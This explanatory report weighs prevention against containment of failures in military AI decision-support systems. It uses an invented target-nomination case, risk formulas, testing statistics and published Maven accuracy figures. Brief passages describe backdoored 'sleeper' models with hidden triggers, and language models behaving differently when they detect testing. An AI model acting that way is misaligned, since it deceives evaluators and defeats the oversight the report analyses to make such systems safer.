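# Preventing or Containing AI Failures in Military Decision-Support Systems

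## What is the choice between preventing AI failures and containing them?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information and gives recommendations to people making decisions about an operation. Armed forces use these systems to merge intelligence from many sources, propose targets and compare courses of action, which are the candidate plans a staff presents to its commander. The systems sometimes make errors, and an armed force can spend money, time and people on making those errors rarer (prevention) or on limiting their effects (containment). It can do both, so the choice is mostly about how to divide resources between them. For example, an engineer who spends a month testing an image classifier cannot use that month to build a fallback for when it fails.

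Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that militaries have used computerised decision aids for decades. The older tools follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output; one of the paper's examples is a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and the path from input to output is often hard to follow. An engineer can check a formula line by line, but mostly has to test a learned model by running it on many cases and counting the mistakes.

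*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) defines decision support as a human using an AI system to make a decision, which excludes physical control such as guiding a missile on its final approach. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's data-fusion and targeting platform, built by the company Palantir. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, 20 people with Maven did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. That leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues more generally that automation may make failures less common but far more serious.

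### A target nomination, from sensor to approval

In an invented example, an army corps is fighting near a town. The town has a depot at its edge, a long building with a walled yard. Enemy forces kept rocket launchers there last year. They have left, and an aid agency now stores grain in the building and parks its trucks in the yard. Last week a liaison officer added the site to the no-strike list, the register of places the corps may not attack.

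The corps's decision-support system takes in drone video, satellite images, intercepted radio traffic, a database of known sites and a two-week-old copy of the no-strike list. An image model marks six heavy trucks in the yard with 91 per cent confidence. Other software matches the position to the database, which still lists the depot as a launcher site, and adds some radio transmissions from nearby. The system then ranks the depot third on a target list and labels it a rocket-launcher site. Beside the label it shows the 91 per cent figure, the sources and an estimate of civilian casualties, which is low because the calculation assumes a military site.

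A targeting analyst opens the entry, looks at the images and asks the system for ways to strike. It offers rocket artillery within five minutes or an aircraft with a smaller bomb in forty. The analyst forwards the artillery option. A legal adviser reads the file, the commander approves the strike, and the software sends the coordinates and the fire order to an artillery battery.

The depot is made up, but the sequence is plausible. It follows a worked case in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, and its automatic last step resembles Maven's. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how the US Army's version of Maven automatically passes target data and fire orders to the artillery once a human has approved. Rosen and Anderson-Samways stress that although a human formally authorises the strike, the system has by then framed the decision. In the example, whether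 the depot was a launcher site had stopped being an open question some steps before the commander chose between two ways of hitting it.

### How the nomination can go wrong

From here on, a failure is an output, or the absence of one, that would lead a user who relied on it to a wrong decision. The definition leaves out the cause because the commander gets the same bad nomination whatever the cause. Engineers often do sort failures by cause, which helps whoever has to repair the software. CSET's *AI Accidents*, for instance, distinguishes failures of robustness (the system meets inputs it cannot handle), specification (it pursues a subtly wrong goal) and assurance (people cannot properly monitor or control it).

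In the case described, the image model was right about the trucks, but the records about the building were out of date. This kind of error can happen without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air-campaign staffs who keep target lists and no-strike lists in separate spreadsheets because classification rules and poor communications stop them from sharing one copy. They warn that an obsolete copy can lead to civilian deaths or strikes on friendly troops. They expect a shared system to fix much of this, and it probably would, but one wrong entry in a shared database reaches everybody. If the analyst and the legal adviser both check the depot against the record that misled the software, both will find that the record agrees with the software. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several checks at once.

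The model could also have mislabelled grain trucks as launchers even though its data was good. This often happens because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which it is used. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a classifier trained on European or winter scenes that then has to find tanks in a desert. The confidence figure offers less protection than it seems to, because classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

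An enemy might have caused the error deliberately. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list spoofed sensor data, corrupted training data and "sleeper" behaviour, which stays hidden in testing and appears only when a particular trigger is present. They also describe systems that pursue the wrong objective with no enemy involved. If developers inadvertently reward a model for choosing targets that are easy to confirm, it may learn to rank those above more important ones. The depot would rank high in such a system because it does not move and there is already a lot of intelligence on it.

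Loss of service is also a failure. Suppose jamming cuts the link and no target list arrives, while real launchers sit in a wood ten kilometres away. A staff of 2,000 could have continued targeting by hand, but a staff of 20 may not be able to.

Finally, a reader can misinterpret a correct output. The 91 per cent at the depot is the model's confidence that the objects are heavy trucks, but an officer in a hurry may take it for a 91 per cent chance that the site is a lawful target. People could disagree about whether the mistake is the officer's or the screen designer's, but it falls under the definition above because the display would mislead a person who relied on it in the ordinary way.

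### From fault to harm

All of these cases follow the same sequence. A fault (the old database entry) leads to a wrong output (the nomination), a person accepts the recommendation, and the rockets cause harm when they land. Each step offers a chance to intervene, and the four main options act at different steps.

| Option | Where it acts | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability engineering | Between the fault and the wrong output | Engineers refresh the database every day and test the system on sites that have changed hands |
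| Fail-safe design | Between the wrong output and the analyst's screen | The software detects that its no-strike list is two weeks old, withholds the nomination and shows a warning |
| Human override | Between the wrong output and the launch | The analyst spots sacks of grain in the drone video and rejects the entry |
| Isolation | Between the wrong output and everything it could set off | The software has no link to the artillery network, so an officer has to enter the coordinates by hand |

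When something goes wrong, a fail-safe system enters a safe state, in which it does no harm. Human override is a person's power to reject, change or stop what the system recommends or does. Isolation limits the networks and data a system can reach and the actions it can take.

Safety engineers have a standard picture for such chains, the bow-tie diagram. It comes from the oil and gas industry, and the British Ministry of Defence explains it in its safety guidance, ASEMS Online's *Bow-Tie Diagram*. The knot in the middle is the "top event", the moment at which people lose control of a hazard. Lines run from the threats on the left to the knot, and from the knot to the possible consequences on the right. The engineer draws barriers across these lines. A barrier is any single check or design feature that can stop the sequence. Those on the left prevent the top event, and those on the right contain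 it. The ministry's example is a fire or explosion in a ship's magazine. Restricted access and the removal of ignition sources go on the left, and blast plates, water sprays and lifeboats go on the right.

Lifeboats illustrate the main argument for containment. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) observe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that nobody has to predict every cause of a sinking to provide them. This matters a good deal for learned models, because nobody can list all the ways they can fail. But lifeboats work because most ships take a while to sink, whereas the artillery option at the depot leaves five minutes before the strike can no longer be called back.

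The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting started with using the bowtie models* uses the term "escalation factors" for the reasons why a barrier may fail or work less well than planned. For human review, the obvious one is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Another is tempo, the number of decisions that a staff has to make in an hour. The bowtie diagram doesn't show how strong a barrier is unless somebody adds numbers, and according to the ministry's guidance, the method gives no way to judge whether the chosen safeguards are sufficient.

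### Which side is human review on?

Whether human review counts as prevention or containment depends on which event the engineer puts at the centre of the bow-tie diagram, known as the top event. Guidance from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes barriers as relevant to whichever top event is under consideration. If the top event is "the system nominates the depot", the analyst, legal adviser and commander act after it, so their review is containment. If it is "rockets hit the depot", they act before it, so their review is prevention. The remaining containment measures are then sending ambulances and cancelling the second salvo.

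Both drawings are correct, but two officials using different ones can agree that prevention deserves more money while one wants to fund software testing and the other wants to fund lawyers. From here on, the top event is the wrong or missing output of the software, whether or not anyone has seen it yet. Reliability engineering is therefore prevention. Fail-safe design and human review are containment because they begin from an output that is already wrong. Isolation is usually containment here because it limits what a bad output can reach, but a closed network also prevents failures by keeping intruders away from the data.

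### Reliable and still unsafe

Even a highly reliable system may need containment, because reliability does not guarantee safety. Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the two are different properties and that a system can have either one without the other. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses.

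Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost during its descent. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded. Engineers knew about this behavior, and it was not a defect. But the specification for the onboard software treated such signals as a sign of touchdown, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact. More reliable legs or code would not have prevented the loss.

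The depot example can go wrong in the same way. The image model correctly finds six heavy trucks, the database returns the record it holds, and a matching rule raises the rank of any known launcher site with heavy vehicles in the yard, as intended. Every component passes its test, but the nomination is still wrong. Leveson defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, so in her terms no component has failed. Under the definition used here, the wrong nomination is a failure. Testing the components one at a time will not find it, so preventing it takes work on the whole system, including the people who update the records.

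Software can also be safe but unreliable. If it withheld every nomination whenever its lists were more than a day old, it would often fail to do its job, but it would have spared the depot. The appeal of such software depends on the circumstances. Dulac and colleagues note that an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences, whereas in war the crew's safety competes with other goals, including speed. If the trucks in the yard had been launchers, withholding the nomination might have led to deaths on the corps's own side.

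### Where the pairing comes from

In *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a CSET policy brief mainly about escalation in a crisis, Hoffman and Kim (2023) wrote that militaries can design AI systems and the decision processes around them to "reduce the likelihood and contain the consequences of AI failures". They reason that nobody can guarantee that a probabilistic system will behave exactly as intended, and that existing techniques for making AI more robust tend to solve one problem while potentially worsening another. These are reasons not to rely on prevention alone, but they do not settle how to balance prevention and containment. The measures Hoffman and Kim propose serve both aims. They recommend requiring certain properties for each mission, such as confidence metrics and safeguards that detect tampering, limiting the questions that commanders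 put to AI, and involving senior decision-makers in testing so that they learn to recognise a failure.

Three years earlier, in February 2020, the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* had announced five principles, including a similar pair. "Reliable" means that AI capabilities have explicit, well-defined uses and undergo testing within those uses throughout their life. "Governable" means that they can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". These principles correspond closely but imperfectly to prevention and containment, since avoiding an unintended consequence may well mean preventing the failure. Deactivation also suits a weapon or a vehicle better than a system that gives advice. Deactivating the corps's software prevents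 further bad nominations but does not affect one that the commander has already approved.

The standing of the 2020 principles has since become less clear. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 did not mention ethical use, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The pairing returned in June, though in different words. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced a memorandum under which fielded systems must be "robust, steerable, controllable". The memorandum also directs departments to ensure that no outside entity, commercial or otherwise, can disable, degrade or modify, without prior approval, an AI system that American forces depend on. A supplier's power to switch off a faulty model might count as containment in a civilian setting, but it could also leave a corps without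 the system in the middle of a battle.

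## How can the two be weighed against each other?

One way to compare a month of software testing with a month of training reviewers is to estimate how much harm each would avoid. The usual estimate is a product:

expected harm = number of decisions × failure rate × share missed by each barrier × harm per failure

Each barrier has its own "share missed," so a system with two checks has two. Prevention lowers the failure rate. Human review and automatic checks lower the shares missed, and a smaller bomb lowers the harm per failure.

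Chemical engineers have used a version of this, called layer of protection analysis, since the 1990s. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, works through the case of a fuel depot that fills tanks from ships 50 times a year. If workers connect the wrong tank once in 200 attempts, a tank could overfill 0.25 times a year, or once in four years, without any barriers. Engineers multiply that frequency by each barrier's probability of failing, and add or improve barriers until the result meets a target. Chambers separates barriers that make an accident less frequent from those that make it less severe, but notes that the calculation is the same for both. He warns against analysing only the worst cause. A tank can also overfill because a gauge sticks or a valve jams, and an analyst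 who leaves out those frequencies will ask for too little protection. A wrong nomination likewise has several possible causes, and the failure rate has to include them all.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a corps's decision-support system produces 1,000 target nominations a week, of which 20 (2 per cent) are wrong. Human review catches half of the wrong ones, and a database check catches 60 per cent of the remaining 10, so 4 errors get through.

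The corps can afford one improvement. If engineers halve the failure rate, 10 nominations are wrong instead of 20, 5 of them survive review and 2 get past the database check. If the corps instead trains its reviewers to catch 75 per cent of wrong nominations, 5 of the 20 survive review and 2 again get past the database check. On these figures, the two improvements are equally effective.

Then an offensive begins, and the system produces 5,000 nominations a week for the same number of reviewers. They have a fifth of the time for each nomination, and the share of errors they catch falls to 20 per cent, or to 30 per cent with the extra training.

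| Option | Errors that get through, 1,000 nominations | Errors that get through, 5,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 4 | 32 |
| Failure rate halved to 1 per cent | 2 | 16 |
| Better-trained reviewers | 2 | 28 |

Without any improvement, errors rise eightfold while volume rises only fivefold, because reviewers now miss 80 per cent of the wrong nominations instead of 50. The better software still halves the total. The training, which was worth as much as the software in the quiet week, now removes only 4 of 32 errors. A barrier's value depends on how well it works at high volume, so it makes sense to compare the options at the volume the corps expects in its busiest week.

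This result assumes that trained reviewers catch only 30 per cent of errors while the software stays at its new failure rate. If they still caught 75 per cent, only 10 errors would get through and training would be the better choice. The two options break even at 60 per cent. The software could also do worse than assumed, because an offensive takes the corps into new terrain. If distribution shift pushes the failure rate back up to 2 per cent, 32 errors get through and the engineers' work has gained nothing. The multiplication also assumes that the barriers are independent, so it gives too low a figure if a common-cause failure can defeat both.

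### How much to spend on each

The formula leaves out what the measures cost. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published a model that includes it. They called spending that lowers the probability of a loss "self-protection" and spending that lowers its size "self-insurance". For someone who cares only about the average cost, the problem is to choose an amount x for protection and an amount y for insurance that minimise

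p(x)L(y) + x + y

where p is the probability of the loss and L is its size. For a decision-support system, p can stand for the chance of a wrong output and L for the average harm that follows from one, after allowing for the chance that a reviewer stops it.

If each extra unit of spending achieves less than the one before, the best plan increases both kinds of spending until the last unit of each saves exactly one unit of expected loss. Any further unit would cost more than it saves. In symbols, −p′(x)L(y) = 1 and −p(x)L′(y) = 1, where p′ and L′ are the rates at which p and L change as spending rises.

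The two conditions also show why protection and insurance are substitutes in this model. Better insurance lowers L, which reduces the saving from protection. Suppose that another week of testing would lower the chance of a wrong output by one percentage point, and that the average harm from a wrong output is equivalent to 200 weeks of staff work. The testing would save two weeks on average, so it is worth doing. If better review has already reduced the average harm to 80 weeks, the same testing would save only 0.8 of a week and is not worth doing. Similarly, in the worked example, a corps that makes both improvements lets 1 error through at 1,000 nominations. Whichever improvement it adds second prevents one error, but would have prevented two on its own.

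All this assumes that one person controls both budgets. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply the model to whole countries, where different agencies usually control them. They imagine an island that floods every other year and stores food for the flood years. Dikes six feet high reduce the floods to one year in six, so the islanders need to store only a fifth as much food each dry year. That saving appears in the accounts of the agency that runs the food stores. If the stores make a flood year as comfortable as a dry one, and the dike agency ignores what it saves the other agency, it sees no benefit in dikes and builds none. Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments that separate the two functions will tend to neglect protection.

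An armed force could make the same mistake if one office pays for software testing and another for legal review, since the testing office's budget is unaffected when a lawyer catches a wrong nomination. The effect is probably weaker than on the island. Reviewers have to read the good nominations as well as the bad ones, so better software reduces their work less than dikes reduce the need for food.

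### When one measure changes the other

In Ehrlich and Becker's formula, spending on prevention affects only the probability of a failure, but more reliable software can also make its users less careful. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 students and members of the public chose uncrewed vehicles for simulated missions with the help of an automated adviser that was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. When the display explained the advice in detail, people with the more reliable adviser rejected 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations, while those with the less reliable one rejected 76 per cent. With a less detailed display, the adviser's reliability made no difference to how often people rejected wrong recommendations. The effect is therefore fragile. It is also the opposite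 of what earlier research might suggest, since *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises that research as finding complacency particularly likely when the aid gives no explanation.

Rarity can have a similar effect even without misplaced trust. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. When targets become rare, the share that people miss can rise from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. People start to demand more evidence before they report a target, while their ability to tell whether one is present hardly changes. Many of these experiments compare searches where half the images contain a target with searches where only a small minority do, so they do not show what happens when a failure rate falls from 2 per cent to 1.

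Overtrust or the rarity of errors cancels the benefit of halving the failure rate only if the share of errors that reviewers miss doubles. In the worked example, that share can't more than double, because reviewers already miss half. Even if they caught nothing, 4 errors would get through, the same number as before. The danger is greater for a unit with good reviewers. If they miss 10 per cent of errors and halving the failure rate makes them miss 20 per cent, as many errors get through as before.

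According to earlier research cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may do worse with a decision aid than without it once its reliability drops below about 70 to 75 per cent. Some prevention therefore has to come first, since adding human review to a poor system may give worse decisions than switching it off.

Containment can also make prevention cheaper. Each time an analyst rejects a nomination and records the reason, engineers gain an example of a real failure. If the analyst at the depot writes that the launcher record is out of date, engineers can correct it and look for other sites that have changed hands. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, includes this possibility in the cost of the measures. Expanding prevention or recovery raises the cost of the other when they compete for the same staff and budget, but lowers it when they share information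 or set-up costs, in which case it can be best to expand them together. The saving must be large enough to outweigh the substitution already in the product p × L, which is possible only if somebody records why each nomination was rejected and passes the records on.

### The cost of blocking good recommendations

Every check that stops wrong nominations will also stop some correct ones, and a full account has to include the cost of losing them:

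cost of wrongful blocking = number of decisions × (1 − failure rate) × share of good recommendations blocked × cost of each

The loss from wrongly rejecting good recommendations can be large, because most recommendations are good. In the worked example, 980 of the 1,000 nominations are correct. If reviewers wrongly reject 5 per cent of them, the corps loses 49 good nominations. Suppose the reviewers reach their 75 per cent catch rate simply by rejecting anything doubtful, and now turn down 15 per cent of the good ones, or 147. The number of errors that get through falls from 4 to 2, but the corps loses 98 more good nominations. The stricter review is worthwhile only if letting one wrong nomination through does more harm than blocking 49 good ones. That may well be true for a strike on an aid depot, but it is less likely for a nomination that would send a drone to take another look.

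Signal detection theory, which Caruso and colleagues use to analyse their experiments, distinguishes two ways reviewers can catch more errors. They can require less evidence before rejecting a recommendation, which reduces misses but increases false alarms, or they can get better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, which can reduce both. Training reviewers to recognise a grain truck makes them better at telling good from bad, whereas ordering them to "be more careful" may only lower the amount of evidence they require. A catch rate alone does not show which has happened, so anyone comparing two review procedures also needs to know how many good recommendations reviewers reject under each.

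More reliable software has the advantage of reducing errors without requiring anyone to be more suspicious. It may also make people more willing to accept good advice. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants with the less detailed display handled correct recommendations worse when the adviser was unreliable. The advantage disappears if engineers reduce the failure rate by making the software withhold every uncertain nomination, because it then withholds good ones too.

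### Dangers that nobody has foreseen

These calculations all need a failure rate, and nobody has one for a kind of failure that no one has thought of yet. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) addressed such dangers in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He contrasted anticipation, which means finding and removing dangers in advance, with resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they arise. Wildavsky argued that the evils that might happen are endless compared with those that have happened, so a society that tries to guard against all of them will use up the resources it needs to respond to the one it missed. It will also learn less, because people find out what is unsafe largely by making mistakes. He proposed guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous evils and keeping a variety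 of methods available for the rest. In his example, a country would avoid relying on any single source of energy. For a corps, the equivalent might be a staff that can still select targets by hand.

Wildavsky accepted that a balance was needed, and that relying on resilience alone would overload the capacity to respond. The 5,000 nominations in the worked example overload the reviewers in roughly this way.

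The main objection is that some harm is irreversible. A power company can replace a bad reactor design, but nobody can undo a strike on the depot, and the people killed there can't benefit from what is learned. Wildavsky himself wrote that the relevant question about risk was who would bear it. He was thinking of poor people paying for expensive energy, but the same question weakens his case when a corps learns from mistakes that harm an aid agency's drivers. According to the publisher's summary of his later book, *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thinks resilience is usually better. The remaining dispute is over how many military decisions should count as exceptions.

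The objection is much weaker against measures that act before anything explodes. When an analyst rejects a nomination, the corps can learn from the error and lose almost nothing. Wildavsky's argument therefore supports spending on checks between the software and the launch, but gives little support to a plan that relies on treating casualties afterward.

The two measures looked equally effective in the worked example, but review is better if the engineers have underestimated the errors caused by faults they do not understand. Suppose they believe that 10 of the 20 wrong nominations come from faults they understand and can fix, so that fixing them would halve the failure rate, as before. But suppose that faults they do not understand cause 40 wrong nominations, making the true total 50. With no improvement, 10 errors get through. Fixing the known faults reduces this to 8, while raising review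 to 75 per cent reduces it to 5. This advantage holds only if reviewers can spot the unfamiliar errors as easily as the familiar ones, which is unlikely if they see only what the software displays.

Nuclear regulators deal with the same uncertainty by requiring several layers of defence, however reliable any one of them is calculated to be. Regulatory Guide 1.174, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists four: a robust plant, measures to prevent core damage, containment of radioactive material, and protection of the public through siting, shelter and evacuation. One reason it gives is that risk analysis leaves out unforeseen kinds of failure. The guide asks for a "reasonable balance" among the layers, which need not mean equal shares. It also prefers engineered features to procedures that people have to carry out, and an operator who wants to rely on procedures instead must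 show that the reliance is not excessive. By that standard, software that withholds a nomination when its no-strike list is out of date is better than an instruction for analysts to check the date.

The weakness of this approach is that it can justify almost any layer. The NRC's own advisory committee complained in a 1999 letter, *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, that officials had made seemingly arbitrary appeals to defence in depth to avoid changes that quantitative analysis supported. A reasonable compromise is to use quantitative analysis for failures with a track record, and to justify an extra layer by naming the gap in knowledge it is supposed to cover.

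### Rare and very large losses

Expected harm is the same whether one person dies in each of a hundred operations or a hundred people die in one of them. Many people would consider the single disaster worse, particularly if it could widen a war, and some other measures of risk give it more weight. The choice of measure can change the balance between prevention and containment.

Chong compares two measures that banks and insurers use. Value at risk at the 95 per cent level is the highest loss in the best 95 cases out of 100. Tail value at risk is the average loss over the worst 5 cases. For example, a hypothetical disaster might have a 4 per cent chance of happening and kill 100 people if it did. Its value at risk is zero, because nothing happens in 96 cases out of 100. Its tail value at risk is 80 deaths, because four of the worst five cases kill 100 people each and the fifth kills nobody.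 If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, the value at risk is still zero, but the tail value at risk is 800 deaths.

Chong proves that, for a simple all-or-nothing loss, the plan that minimises value at risk plus costs spends on prevention alone, containment alone or neither. Once prevention has pushed the probability of the loss below the threshold, the size of the loss no longer affects value at risk. It always affects tail value at risk, and the best plan under that measure may combine prevention and containment. An armed force that requires only that the chance of a catastrophic error stay below some figure therefore gives its officials no reason to pay for containment once they have met that requirement.

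A cautious commander would not necessarily favour prevention over containment. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) sets out the standard model, in which a person who spends e on prevention and still suffers the loss is worse off by e than someone who suffers it having spent nothing. Prevention therefore makes the worst outcome less likely but slightly worse. Containment that works makes that outcome less bad, and Chong cites research from 1985 which found that greater risk aversion increases spending on containment more reliably than spending on prevention. A corps that spends its whole budget on testing has no means of containing the failure if its system still fails during a battle.

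## How far can engineering and testing lower the failure rate?

The best argument for prevention is that it doesn't depend on anyone's attention during a crisis. If engineers correct the depot's database entry in March, the correction still works during an offensive in June, even with only one tired analyst on duty. In the worked example, better software kept its value in the busy week, while most of the benefit of training reviewers disappeared. Engineers can also do the work in peacetime, and one correction protects every unit that uses the software.

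Engineers can often lower the failure rate a good deal, especially early on. It is harder to show how low the rate has become, and harder still to show that it will stay that low in a war.

### The reliability toolkit

The work starts with a narrow statement of what the system is for, including the objects, sensors, terrain and decisions it covers. This helps prevent people from using the system for jobs its developers did not prepare it for. CSET warned in an April 2025 report that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse. For the corps's image model, the statement might be "finds heavy vehicles in daylight drone video of open country". An officer who read this would know that the model cannot establish whether a depot is a launcher site.

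The next step is to improve the data. Updating the records addresses failures like the one at the depot, and collecting images from the places where the corps expects to fight addresses distribution shift. Both take a lot of work. Training a single algorithm for Maven might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. Some of the data does not exist because wars are rare, and CSET adds that deception and sensor placement skew the existing data.

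Robustness training helps a model handle conditions that the collected images do not cover well. Developers alter the training images, for example by adding snow or blur or by hiding part of a vehicle, and train the model to give the same answer as for the originals. They can also add patterns that an enemy might use to fool the model. This training often reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, and a model trained to handle one kind of alteration may still handle another poorly. Developers therefore have to decide which conditions matter most, which is easier when the statement of use is narrow.

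Calibration deals with misleading confidence figures. A classifier is well calibrated if about 91 per cent of the answers it gives with 91 per cent confidence are right. Engineers check this on cases the model has not seen and rescale its scores if it is overconfident. Rescaling does not change the answers, but it gives users a better idea of which ones to doubt and lets designers set a confidence level below which the software withholds its answer. Calibration that holds in one place may not hold elsewhere. Calibration also would not have shown the officer at the depot that the 91 per cent referred to trucks.

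In developmental testing, engineers check the software against its specification under controlled conditions, which finds faults in components. In operational testing, ordinary users work with the whole system under realistic conditions. Only operational testing is likely to catch an error like the depot nomination, in which no component was faulty, so the Pentagon's cuts to its operational test office could let more such errors go undetected.

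In red-teaming, people play the enemy and search for inputs that make the system fail. This can expose weaknesses to spoofed sensors, corrupted training data and hidden triggers, which engineers can then try to fix. Finding no weakness is only weak evidence that none exists, because the trigger may be something nobody tried.

Engineers continue to monitor the system after it enters service by comparing incoming data with the training data, recording which recommendations turned out to be wrong, and looking for a rising error rate. They can then catch distribution shift and stale records before these cause many more errors, though usually not before the first. CSET recommends certifying units regularly rather than once, and sharing performance figures with the people who test and develop the software.

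### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose testers run the system on n cases, drawn at random from the conditions in which the corps will use it, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5 per cent when np is about 3. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

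| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for the corps to produce that many nominations, at 1,000 a week | Time to check them, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | nearly 6 years | 50,000 hours |

A single failure raises the number of cases needed for the middle row from 3,000 to about 4,700. A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, it has a one-in-twenty chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about three in four.

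Even modest improvements take some effort to confirm. A comparison needs about 2,300 checked cases for each version of the software to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take at the far stricter standards of aircraft control. If a program has one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly and can be tested much faster than real time. A program with one input a day would need only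 1.3 years of testing to the same standard if each test took a tenth of a second.

Decision-support software partly fits the exception. The corps's system produces about six nominations an hour, and a computer could rerun thousands of old cases overnight. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. For a target nomination, testers would have to find out what was in the building, which would probably take more than ten minutes a case.

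Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. They also found diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total time spent on testing rose nearly twelvefold. This happens because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and repairing them lowers the failure rate less.

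A corps may not need software with a one-in-a-billion failure rate. For advice that people will check before acting on it, a rate of 1 in 1,000 might well be acceptable, and running the 3,000 test cases needed to demonstrate that rate is feasible. It is harder to know whether those cases resemble the next war.

### When the conditions change

The 3/n bound assumes that test cases and real cases come from the same population. If 1 nomination in 100 comes from conditions absent from the tests, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100 even after 300,000 clean trials, because the trials contain no evidence about those cases.

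Maven's accuracy has varied widely with conditions. Its models succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of yellow dust, according to *Point, click, destroy*. They also had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. According to figures that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions.

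These percentages are old and probably understate what current models can do, but more recent public statements are less specific. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run Maven's imagery work since 2023, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", which can't be compared with the older figures. In an interview by Burnett and Kelly (2026) for the American broadcaster NPR, Manson recalled hearing a claim that errors could be controlled fairly well, though she thought this needed continual testing. Whatever the current average is, the Philippine result supports her, because a unit that had tested the models only in Afghanistan would have expected 30 mistakes in 100 but encountered 70.

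Updates are the usual remedy, and they can work quickly. UAS Vision reported that during Maven's first trials in the Middle East, in 2017, a handful of software updates raised its accuracy from about 60 to about 80 per cent in little more than a week. But an update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because they were run on a different program. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to how much a bad repair can reduce reliability. Engineers can rerun a fixed set of old cases after every update. This takes little effort and reveals abilities that the model has lost, but it cannot replace fresh trials, particularly if developers have been tuning the model to pass that set.

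The bound assumes that cases are drawn at random, but an enemy can choose them. Suppose a certain pattern of netting makes the model mistake a launcher for a lorry, and the pattern appears by chance in 1 image out of 100,000. The tests will almost certainly miss it. An enemy who discovers it can put the netting on every launcher, and the failure rate for launchers then approaches 100 per cent. Large language models add a further difficulty because they can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested.

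### Faster plans, and mostly better ones

The most detailed recent results for planning software come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams spend about two weeks building tools alongside air battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and weapons in battle. The Air Force then compares crews working with and without the tools.

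In the second experiment, in July 2025, seven teams built software to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did without them. Their accuracy matched that of people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.
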